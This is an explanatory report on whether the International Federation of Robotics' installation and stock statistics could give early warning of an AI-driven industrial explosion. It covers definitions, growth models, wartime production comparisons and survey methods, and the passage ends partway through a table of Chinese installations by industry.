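# Robot deployment statistics as an early warning of AI-driven physical automation

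## What counts as a robot, and what an early warning would have to show

Robot deployment statistics are counts of the robots that factories, warehouses and other workplaces buy and use. The best-known come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), about 5 million industrial robots were at work at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed a little over 600,000 during 2025. At that growth rate, the number of working robots would double in about eight years.

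Some forecasters expect something much faster. They think sufficiently capable AI would let robots build more robots, and that physical production could then grow many times faster than it ever has. This hypothesis is called an industrial explosion. Whether people would see one in the robot figures early enough to respond depends on what the figures count, which isn't obvious, and on what standard a warning has to meet.

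### Who does the counting

The IFR is a non-profit founded in 1987. Its members are robot makers, national robotics associations and research institutes, and its stated aims include promoting and strengthening the robotics industry. Member companies that supply industrial robots must report their figures to it. Other suppliers can choose to report, directly or through a national association.

*World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook on industrial robots, says the main purpose of its statistics is to inform the robotics industry about itself (Müller, 2025). That purpose shapes the numbers, because the categories follow what suppliers make and want to know about. When the IFR invited makers of humanoid robots to submit their figures, it told them the results would help with marketing and negotiations with investors. Nobody designed these statistics to give early warning of automation, so they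 would do so only by luck.

### Industrial, service and humanoid robots

The IFR takes most of its definitions from ISO 8373:2021, the international standard for robotics vocabulary. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes, used in industrial automation. An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn. The welding arm on a car assembly line is a familiar example.

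In this definition, "automatically controlled" rules out an arm that a person steers with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change the motions without rebuilding the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that a user can adapt the machine to a different job. As Müller explains, the count therefore leaves out most dedicated equipment, such as a loader that belongs to one machine tool and runs off its controls, a device that only places parts on circuit boards, or an automated storage system. A factory that makes one product in enormous numbers needs flexible arms less than a factory that changes models every few years. An industrial explosion might therefore run largely on dedicated machinery, and the robot count would miss that part of it.

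A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment. A wheeled vehicle that carries goods across a warehouse is a service robot. So is one that carries parts across a factory, because without an arm it cannot qualify as an industrial robot. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. These numbers are less reliable than the industrial ones because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year. The IFR strongly discourages readers from comparing one year's report with another's, which makes the series hard to use for detecting acceleration.

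The newest category is the humanoid, a robot with a human-like torso, arms and perception that moves on legs or wheels in spaces built for people. One example is a two-legged machine that lifts boxes off a conveyor. The IFR estimates that about 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, were sold in 2025. Other organisations use different definitions in their counts.

Some machines appear in both the industrial and the service robot statistics. If a supplier mounts a robot arm on a self-driving base, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. It also counts a robot bartender in both sets, because the arm that pours the drinks is an industrial type doing a service job. Adding the two totals therefore counts these machines twice. This makes little difference today because they are rare, but it would matter more if mobile machines with arms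 became the industry's main product, which is roughly what humanoid makers hope for.

### Flow and stock

The industrial robot statistics contain two headline numbers, and they behave very differently. Installations are a flow: the robots newly put into use in a year. The operational stock is the estimated number in use at the year's end. The link between them is simple:

stock this year = stock last year + installations − retirements

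The IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives 542,076 installations for 2024 and a stock of 4,663,773 robots. About 600,000 more were installed in 2025, and the stock grew 9% to just under 5.1 million, which implies that about 180,000 were retired.

Annual robot installations grew by 0.1% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, but the growth rate of the stock barely changed, from 8.9% to 9%. One year's installations are only about an eighth of the stock, so a change in installations takes years to have its full effect on the stock.

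The same thing would happen in a real boom. Suppose that installations doubled every year from the 2025 level, and hold retirements at 200,000 a year to keep the sum easy:

| | Installations (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual, rounded) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 9% |
| First year of doubling | 1.2 | 6.1 | 20% |
| Second year | 2.4 | 8.3 | 36% |
| Third year | 4.8 | 12.9 | 56% |
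| Fourth year | 9.6 | 22.3 | 73% |

After one year of this, the flow has grown 100% and the stock 20%. A newspaper reader could easily attribute the 20% rise to a good year in the car industry. The stock is a reasonable measure of how much robot labour the world has, but the flow is much better for detecting a change of pace.

### From capacity to useful work

"Robots made" can also mean several things. Capacity is the output a factory could reach if it ran as designed, and production is its actual output. The robots are then sold, delivered, installed, and finally put to productive use, when they do work that somebody needed done. Each step comes later than the one before and provides better evidence about the physical economy, so earlier signals are weaker.

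Counts can differ widely from one step to the next. A company can announce a plant for 100,000 robots a year and build a tenth of that. The IFR would prefer to count installations, but it accepts shipments because many suppliers know only how many robots they shipped. Müller points out that at the end of the year a shipped robot may still be in transit, in storage, or with a system integrator (a firm that builds complete production lines around robots).

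Sales of humanoids are weak evidence of how much factory work they now do. The IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey* asks makers for the number of machines that have begun productive operation at the customer's site, with shipments as the fallback. But CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), citing the IFR, reports that most of the 7,000 went to institutions and companies that wanted them for developing AI models. Many also still need teleoperation, meaning that a person controls them from a distance.

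Sales figures can also undercount robots because they omit captive use, where a company builds robots and keeps them for its own plants. This was a side issue for most of the industry's history, but it would matter much more if robots were building robots, because a company would first want to use its robots to make more of them.

### The event to detect

"AI-driven physical automation" is too vague to test a warning against. A testable definition needs a countable quantity and a threshold that ordinary growth does not reach. One candidate is that world production of robots that can do factory or warehouse work, all types combined, at least doubles every year for three years in a row.

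Three doublings would raise annual output from 600,000 industrial robots to 4.8 million, nearly as many as the world has now. The IFR forecasts growth of only about 7% a year, from 655,000 installations in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Prompt and complete figures would make the difference obvious without subtle statistics, but the actual figures may be late or incomplete.

The words "world", "all types together" and "three years" exclude growth that would mean little, since small numbers double easily. Carmakers in Brazil installed 212% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, but the total was still only about 2,100. Humanoid sales could double several times and still be small compared with the industrial total. The restriction to factory and warehouse work excludes consumer robots, which would otherwise dominate the total. Households bought almost 34.2 million of them in 2025, 37% more than the year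 before.

Other thresholds are also defensible. If output grew 40% a year for a decade, it would increase nearly thirtyfold without ever meeting this definition. Counting units also treats a small, cheap arm as equal to one that lifts car bodies. But a definition with known faults is better than none, because without one, people could mistake any rise in the figures for the start of the explosion.

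### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled a list of statistics that track the rises and falls of the American economy. The Conference Board, the business research organisation that maintains the main US indexes, sorts these statistics by timing in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001). Leading indicators tend to turn before the economy does. For example, builders get housing permits before starting work, so a fall in permits this spring points to less building later in the year. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy because they largely measure economic activity directly. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn after the economy does.

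Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which event it is compared with. Robot installations are a coincident indicator of the event defined above, since the two are very nearly the same thing, and the stock of robots lags behind it. An earlier warning has to come from orders for robots, purchases of motors and gears, or construction of new robot plants, which precede installations as building permits precede houses. Installations might well lead the later consequences of automation, such as a collapse in factory employment, because robots have to arrive before they can replace anyone.

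### Four tests for a warning

A useful warning comes before the event, reaches people in time to act, and rarely gives a false alarm or misses a real event.

Whether an indicator comes before the event depends partly on which stage of the event one wants to catch. The first year of doubling is part of the event, but it could still warn of the third year, when the numbers are four times larger.

A statistic can change early but still be published too late to warn people. The Conference Board requires a good indicator to be published reasonably promptly, and no quarterly series meets its strict standard. The IFR's figures are annual, and those for 2025 came out on 24 September 2026. If robot output were doubling every year, factories would by then be producing robots at more than twice the rate in the new report. If output were doubling every six months, they would be producing about five times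 as many. How much delay is tolerable depends on the planned response, since a factory safety rule takes longer to write than a press release.

False alarms are a familiar weakness of economic indicators. An old rule of thumb takes three monthly falls in a row in the Conference Board's leading index, which combines ten series, as a sign of recession. The handbook lists thirteen such runs between 1959 and 2000, leaving out those that fell within recessions. Seven began in the year before a recession, two began only as the recession did, and four were not closely followed by one. In July 2022, the Conference Board announced that the index was signalling a recession, which Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, expected to start around the end of that year or early in 2023. The Conference Board repeated the warning every month while the economy kept growing,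 then withdrew it in February 2024, as Kitco's *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reported.

The handbook recommends looking at how long a movement lasts (duration), how large it is (depth) and how widely it has spread (diffusion). These questions are also useful for robot figures. In 2025 China installed almost 60,000 more industrial robots than in the year before, which was about equal to the world's entire increase. Japan's installations fell by 19% and Germany's by 8%. A rise in one country is weaker evidence of a worldwide change than an equal rise across many, although an industrial explosion could start in one country, and China would be an obvious candidate.

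Requiring stronger evidence can always reduce false alarms, but it also means missing more real events. If the recession rule requires four monthly falls instead of three, it loses two of its four false signals, but also any signal ahead of the recessions that began in 1980 and 1981. A robot alarm that required three years of doubling would rarely go off by mistake, but by then the event would have happened.

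Misses are also the hardest of the four to measure. The Conference Board could check its index against six recessions in four decades, but there has been no industrial explosion to check robot statistics against. The historical record can therefore show how often a given threshold would have raised a false alarm, but not how often it would have missed a real explosion. Assessing the risk of misses requires working out how an expansion might go uncounted, whether through captive use, dedicated machines that fall outside the definition, or new manufacturers that do not report to the IFR.

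## How fast robot fleets could grow if AI drove the growth

Estimates of the speed of an industrial explosion come from models and historical comparisons. The speed matters for early warning because a robot fleet that doubled every eight months would leave far less time to react than today's fleet, which doubles every eight years.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of AI-driven industrial growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note that they call rough. At first AI directs human workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and automated factories build more factories and robots, doubling about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually very small machines do the building, and doublings take days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to begin after AI has started to speed up its own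 development, because physical work is harder to automate than thinking and building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Benjamin Todd, 2025) estimates potential robot production from the weight of cars built each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which together weigh about 135 billion kilograms, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories could produce half their current output by weight as robots, they would make roughly a billion a year, and they could perhaps reach that rate in under five years. Todd assumes the robots can fully substitute for people in physical jobs, which today's robots cannot do.

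In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligent AI arrives at the end of 2027 and takes charge of converting factories in special economic zones. By the end of 2028, these factories make a million robots a month. Without outside supplies, the zones would double their output in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time. The same group's later scenario, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), has superintelligence arriving in 2030 instead, unless governments act to delay it.

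The most detailed model is *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work. The economy would double every 1.2 years if plants ran round the clock, allowing for costlier mining and construction delays. Doubling would take about 2.2 years if people consumed a good part of the output.

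### The growth formula

A short formula shows what these estimates depend on. Take a fleet of N robots, each producing y dollars' worth of goods a year after its running costs. The owners reinvest a share s, so they spend N × y × s a year on expansion. If one more robot costs c dollars, that buys N × y × s ÷ c new machines. Meanwhile a fraction d of the fleet wears out. Subtract the losses, divide by N, and the result is:

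growth rate = (y × s ÷ c) − d

The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the growth rate (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

As an example in round numbers, suppose a robot working one shift produces $50,000 a year, its owners reinvest half of that in more robots, and a new robot costs $100,000. Reinvestment then adds 25% to the fleet each year, and 10% of the fleet retires, so the fleet grows 15% a year. The other rows change the cost or the working hours.

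| Half of output reinvested | Output per robot | Full cost | Retirement | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | $50,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| One shift, half the cost | $50,000 | $50,000 | 10% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Three shifts | $150,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 65% | 1.1 years |
| Three shifts, faster wear | $150,000 | $100,000 | 30% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| One shift, triple the cost | $50,000 | $300,000 | 10% | −2% | fleet shrinks |

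So modest changes in the inputs can make the difference between slow and explosive growth. The result depends almost entirely on c, which must be the full cost of putting one more robot to work, much more than the price of the robot.

Cheaper robots help a fleet grow faster, but their price isn't the main limit on its growth. By Binder's numbers, a $30,000 humanoid that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. If all the earnings were reinvested, the formula has the fleet doubling about once a month. Binder doesn't believe it would grow that fast, because each new robot also needs machine tools, a building, electricity and steel. In his fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling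 time from 1.2 years to 2.1 years at present working hours.

Forethought also estimates a doubling time of about one year, using two rougher methods. First, US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better management could shorten that. Second, a $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises this estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one. The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and all of these calculations assume full automation from the start.

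Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025) model the same problem more formally in *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*. In their model, human labour no longer competes, and output comes from robots and traditional capital such as assembly lines. The main decision is how to divide investment between the two. If robots need other machines to work with, each extra robot is worth less when those machines lag behind, so y falls as the fleet grows and the simple formula overstates growth.

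### Learning curves

The formula holds cost fixed, but manufactured goods usually get cheaper with experience. On a learning curve, each doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made, cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. Todd uses 20%, the figure for solar energy, from a range of 5% to 40% across industries. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000. It would still cost about $60,000 at 5% per doubling, but only about $600 at 40%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has yet measured for humanoids at scale.

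If retirements are small, halving the cost of a robot roughly doubles the growth rate. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, halving it takes about three doublings. Forethought, looking at other industries, expects between one and five. Suppose the fleet at first doubles every year, and its doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the next three take nine months, so the total stays under six years however many doublings follow. Growth can't keep accelerating like this, because the time needed to build a plant limits it long before the six years are up. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows that once the doubling time gets close to the construction time, more productive machines add very little. His central estimate, with production methods redesigned around cheap robot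 labour, is a doubling every four to eight months.

The rule ties price to cumulative output, so new products get cheaper fastest. A young humanoid industry can double its cumulative output within a year, while makers of industrial arms, with more than 5 million in use, need most of a decade at today's pace. A steep fall in humanoid prices is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. Prices of four-legged robots have already fallen steeply. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that Chinese makers had undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with basic models at about $1,600.

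### How many doublings away

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, more than twice the IFR's count of full-size machines sold. From there, and from the 600,000 or so industrial robots installed that year, the distance to very large numbers is:

| Output in 2025 | Doublings to 10 million a year | Doublings to 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 industrial robots | 4.1 | 7.4 |
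| 16,000 humanoids | 9.3 | 12.6 |

At the 7% annual growth that the IFR forecasts, installations of industrial robots would double about every ten years, reaching 10 million a year in the 2060s and 100 million a year around the end of the century. If installations doubled every year, they would reach 10 million a year in four years and 100 million in a little over seven.

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is about four doublings above the current installation rate. The scenario puts nearly all of this growth in 2028, so output would have to double roughly every three months. An annual survey would show the whole expansion as a single data point, published the following autumn.

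Slower versions could also be hard to see, in their case because the robot sector would be tiny for most of the years before the economy doubled. A sector that doubles annually is only 3% of the economy's size five years before it matches the economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers investors who divert a fixed share of national income into a self-reproducing robot sector. If they divert 13%, about what the US now invests in structures, equipment and housing, the economy doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve.

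### Wartime conversion

The closest historical comparison is the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, when car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after such shocks. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
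| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The full historical range is wider, because theirs excludes synthetic rubber, which sped up more, and drones, which sped up less. For established products such as robotic arms, their range gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. The yearly doubling that would count as the event to detect falls within that range. These estimates come from growth managed by people, not AI.

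Todd's five-year route to a billion humanoids a year looks ambitious beside this record. Starting from 10,000 a year, production would have to grow tenfold every year, more than twice the highest multiplier in the table. Todd acknowledges that without converted car factories, the same growth would take 17 years of annual doubling, and guesses that superintelligent help could make production grow 2 to 10 times faster than history would suggest. *AI 2027* assumes a conversion about five times faster than the wartime one, but describes this as very uncertain. Kokotajlo went further in a reply to *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessing that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Nothing in the wartime record supports that speed, so his guess depends entirely on how much superintelligence could accelerate production.

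Estimates based on factory construction and parts supply are lower. Denain and Rivière find that a new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If robots became broadly useful at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their estimates exclude robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first waves of production.

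The war also shows that growth can be explosive for several years without being self-sustaining. Arms output collapsed as soon as governments stopped ordering, even though a count of tanks in 1943 would have looked much like the start of an industrial explosion.

### Mines, energy and parts

Binder argues that material shortages, which critics often expect to stop such growth, would barely slow it because mining is a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and mines for iron and other ores about one and a half times as much, his growth rate would fall by only 0.02 from 0.79 a year. In comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson adds that shortages of raw materials have never stopped growth before, so sceptics should explain why they would now. That argument is weaker, because past growth was slow enough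 to give miners decades to find and open new deposits.

Oil is a more serious problem, because Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the reserves. Running everything on solar power with batteries, or on nuclear power, cuts the growth rate to between 0.45 and 0.50 a year, so the economy doubles in about a year and a half. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this wasn't nearly enough, and Binder agreed. Energy is also the slowest essential sector to start growing. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, it would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

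Narrow shortages are harder to rule out with this method. An input-output table averages over whole industries, and Binder had to merge his 398 industries into 71 to model the transition, so a shortage of one component would not show up. Denain and Rivière identify the precision reducer as a likely shortage. This gearbox turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Current world supply would cover only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. They think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do. Readers of Binder's series suggested chips as another bottleneck. Binder doubts it because chips are a small share of the capital required, but he concedes that the figures for a larger sector could hide a chip shortage.

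### Demand, regulation and dexterity

Another reader of the series asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" The usual answer is that most of the output would go to factories buying machines from one another and rival states buying weapons. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested only half of what it made would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods reaching people. Having uses for the output doesn't guarantee that owners would keep reinvesting once they were rich. Binder expects they would, because anyone who stopped would fall behind a competitor. The reinvested share, s in the formula, is as much a political choice as an economic one.

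Governments could also ban the expansion, but Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain because a state or country that refused the robots would lose factories to its neighbours. Even people who want a slowdown seem to expect fast growth. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the *AI 2040* plan, in which China and the US agree to delay superintelligence but growth is still on the scale of a doubling every year.

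Ordinary delays in adoption may slow the growth of robot fleets more than bans do. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* recalls a company whose warehouse robots worked fine six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, probably because of maintenance, reliability work and thin margins. Waymo's driverless taxis face similar delays. Another speaker, Binder, replies that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will come in 2030 or 2050. That may be right about the eventual size of the economy, but those few years are most of the time a warning system has, and slow adoption would give people longer to see the growth coming.

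Growth also depends on whether robots can do the work. A reader with manufacturing experience told Todd that cars are the wrong comparison, because complex robots need fine tolerances and long calibration, and people still build such machines by hand. The reader said that moving from laboratory to mass production could take 20 years. Binder argues that dexterity matters less than it seems. People with split-hook prostheses farm and weld, and factories could mount tools directly on robot arms instead of shaping them for fingers. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This works only if those people can learn that task and get to where it needs doing. Robots would also save much less labour than this calculation suggests if they stopped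 every hour for a person to untangle a cable.

### Output could rise before robot numbers do

Physical output might also grow a lot with few new robots. In the first of Forethought's stages, workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, advises each worker in real time and reorganises whole plants. *AI 2027* describes a version of this in which AI instructs building workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold gain by multiplying three guesses. Workers about double their productivity by approaching the standard of the best workers, better-run firms add a factor of three, and office workers who move into manual jobs add another factor of two. The product is twelve, which they round down to ten.

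The factor of three looks generous. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites US data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to problems AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management, which suggests a gain of perhaps 15% to 20%. Some of the difference between this figure and the factor of three may come from measurement, since output per worker varies more between firms than output per unit of all inputs. Even so, a tenfold rise before the robots arrive seems unlikely on this evidence.

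Longer hours are a more dependable source of early growth. Running US plants round the clock, without better technology, raises the maximum growth rate in Binder's model from 0.56 to 0.79 a year. He expects rising prices to bring idle factories back into use in the first years of a boom, probably with more people working in them. Robot arms already installed would also run at night. None of this would increase the robot count, and the number of robots per factory worker could fall.

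Output of machinery and primary metals would surge before the number of robots does. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output of both doubles within months because the US now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. The new robot workforce starts from almost nothing and passes 20 million only around the fourth year.

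## The annual survey of industrial robot installations

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has published yearly figures on industrial robots since 1993, and researchers rely on them because no comparable source covers so many countries for so long. The survey would eventually record a rapid increase in the number of robots, but how soon and how clearly would depend on which companies report and how the IFR processes their reports.

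### From supplier to statistic

The survey starts with the companies that make robots. IFR's *World Robotics 2023* (2023), a presentation of that year's results, puts their number below 180, so the IFR can realistically keep track of most of the industry. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), an academic review of the database, describes the procedure. Each supplier fills in two questionnaires. One breaks down its installations by country and application, such as welding or packaging, and the other by country and customer industry. The IFR checks that the totals match, then compares the results with figures collected by national robotics associations. It also uses the associations' data for companies that don't report to it directly.

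Jurkat and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that the database covers more than 90% of the world market. Chinese companies' share of new robots in China has since grown, from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. The IFR gets its data on these companies from the China Robot Industry Alliance, which, Müller notes, can legally report only its own members' figures. In 2025 Chinese brands accounted for 195,000 installations in their home market, almost a third of the world total. If the alliance's figures missed a tenth of Chinese suppliers' home sales, the world total would be about 20,000 robots too low, a tolerable error. The error would be much more serious if new Chinese manufacturers grew very fast before joining the alliance.

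An outside count gives some support to the IFR's rough total for 2023 and its finding that the market did not grow. Interact Analysis' *Over 500,000 industrial robots shipped in 2023* (2024) put shipments at about the same level as in 2022. The IFR later reported 541,302 installations for 2023, 2% fewer than the year before.

Because the IFR accepts shipments in place of installations, the world total is more reliable than the figures for individual countries. When a maker sells directly to a factory, the shipping date and destination are usually close to the date and place of installation. But system integrators often export the production lines they build, so a robot may end up in a different country from the one it was shipped to. When a maker sells through a retailer, it may not know where the robot went. Counting shipments has a small advantage for early warning, because a robot enters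 the figures before it starts work. However, the figures would also include robots stockpiled in warehouses during a speculative boom.

The IFR also has to keep each company's sales confidential, so it suppresses any data point with fewer than four non-zero observations, which in practice means fewer than four companies. If only three companies supplied robots for metal casting in some country, the IFR would show a zero for metal casting there and move the robots into a broader "unspecified" class. For small countries it may publish the details only for a group of neighbours. Jurkat and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't apply to regions, continents or the world, so a robot-building boom would still raise the world total. Its origin could be hard to find, though, because a boom could plausibly begin with two or three companies supplying robots to a new kind of factory, and the entry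 for that industry could then be zero.

Other omissions affect the total itself. The review confirms that the IFR counts only robots sold on the open market, which leaves out those that companies build for their own use. It also criticises the IFR for not adjusting for quality, so a robot from 2019 counts the same as one from 1993. A software update that let existing arms do twice as much work would likewise leave the count unchanged.

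### The stock as a running sum

The IFR estimates the operational stock of robots in every country except Japan by assuming that each robot works for exactly 12 years. The stock is therefore the sum of the last 12 years of installations, which anyone with the yearly series can calculate. For Japan, the national robotics association reports how many robots are in use.

The table does this for the end of 2025. It uses the IFR's world totals for 2015 and for 2021 onwards. For the other years, it adds the figures for Asia and Australia, Europe, and the Americas from *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025). Those sums are slightly low because they omit Africa and robots with no known destination.

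| Year | Installations (thousands) | Running sum (thousands) | Leaves the stock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 213 | 213 | 2026 |
| 2015 | 254 | 467 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 297 | 764 | 2028 |
| 2017 | 393 | 1,157 | 2029 |
| 2018 | 415 | 1,572 | 2030 |
| 2019 | 376 | 1,948 | 2031 |
| 2020 | 379 | 2,327 | 2032 |
| 2021 | 526 | 2,853 | 2033 |
| 2022 | 553 | 3,406 | 2034 |
| 2023 | 541 | 3,947 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 542 | 4,489 | 2036 |
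| 2025 | 603 | 5,092 | 2037 |

The result, 5.09 million, agrees with the IFR's published 5 million and 9% growth. It cannot match them exactly because some regions are missing and Japan uses a separate method.

The last column shows a quirk of the method. Installations jumped in 2017, so an unusually large group of robots will leave the stock in 2029. Largely for this reason, growth in the stock will slow from 9% in 2025 to about 6% in 2029 if installations follow the IFR's current forecast. Someone watching only the stock would conclude that automation was slowing, even though factories would be buying more robots than ever.

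The IFR doubts its assumption that robots last 12 years on average. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000, carried out with major robot makers, which suggested that the true average might be closer to 15 years. Tax rules assume a shorter life, with depreciation periods of 5 or 6 years in Germany and 5 in the United States, but Müller thinks these are too short because owners can refurbish robots. The recently popular cheap robots probably last less than 5 years. Because nobody can count the robots in every factory, the IFR plans to keep the 12-year assumption for now.

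The plausible range for the number of working robots is wide because it depends on how long robots last. The stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2.8 million if every robot lasted only 5 years, and about 5.6 million if every robot lasted 15. The higher figure assumes that installations in 2011 and 2012 were similar to the 172,000 of 2013. The growth rate is much less sensitive to the assumed lifetime. Even with a 5-year life, the stock would have grown by about 9% in 2025, so the assumption has little effect on detecting an acceleration.

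The IFR's assumption that robots last twelve years would distort its stock estimates more during a decline than during a boom. If a boom consisted of cheap arms that wore out after four years, the IFR would keep counting them for another eight. If the tank factories of the Second World War had been making robots, the official stock would have stayed high well into the 1950s under the same assumption.

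Researchers often replace the 12-year rule with gradual wear, removing 5%, 10% or 15% of the stock each year. Jurkat and colleagues find that 5% comes closest to the IFR's own stock figures. They also calculate that the 12-year rule removed an average of about 7% of the world stock each year between 1993 and 2019, and never less than 4.6%. In 2025 it removed less than 4%, because more than half of the counted stock had been installed in the last five years.

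### Growth in jumps

Installations rose unevenly from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, an average of 9% a year. They reached a record in 2018, fell in 2019 and barely moved in 2020. In 2021 they jumped by 31%, to 22% above the 2018 record, according to Robots-Blog's *World Robotics Report*. Much of that increase came from China, where Beijing Review's *China installs record number of industrial robots in 2022* (2023) reports a rise of 57%.

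Annual installations plateaued after 2021. Factories installed 552,946 robots in 2022, 541,302 in 2023 and 542,076 in 2024, so a warning in 2021 that a takeoff had begun would have been a false alarm.

The plateau had ordinary causes. Electronics makers and carmakers together buy about half of all industrial robots, so the total follows their investment plans. Müller (2024), in *Executive summary World Robotics 2024 Industrial Robots*, reports that electronics companies cut robot purchases by 20% in 2023, when supply bottlenecks eased and they ran down inventories. European installations rose by 9% that year as factories finished delayed projects, then fell by 8% in 2024. Carmakers bought 7% fewer robots in 2024 because weak demand for battery electric cars had reduced their need for new capacity.

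The 11% rise in 2025 is unremarkable compared with this record. It is slightly above the ten-year average and comes after three years of almost no growth. Installations have grown by only about 3.5% a year since 2021.

### Where the 2025 growth came from

Almost all of it came from China. The 2025 figures below are from the IFR, which rounds some of them.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
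| China | 295,045 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 34,164 | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 44,453 | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,596 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 26,982 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 9,100 | 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | 8,783 | 7,800 | −11% |
| World | 542,076 | 603,000 | +11% |

China now accounts for 59% of the world's installations. Installations in the rest of the world rose by less than 1%. The United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market, and India's installations have grown by 27% a year since 2020, though from a very low level. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell by 11%.

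The Chinese increase was concentrated in a few industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the 2025 figures and growth rates for the three largest buyers, and China Daily published the 2024 figures for electronics and cars. The remaining entries are calculated from these.

| Chinese industry | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal and machinery | 54,700 | 78,700 | 24,000 |
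| Automotive | 57,200 | 78,900 | 21,700 |
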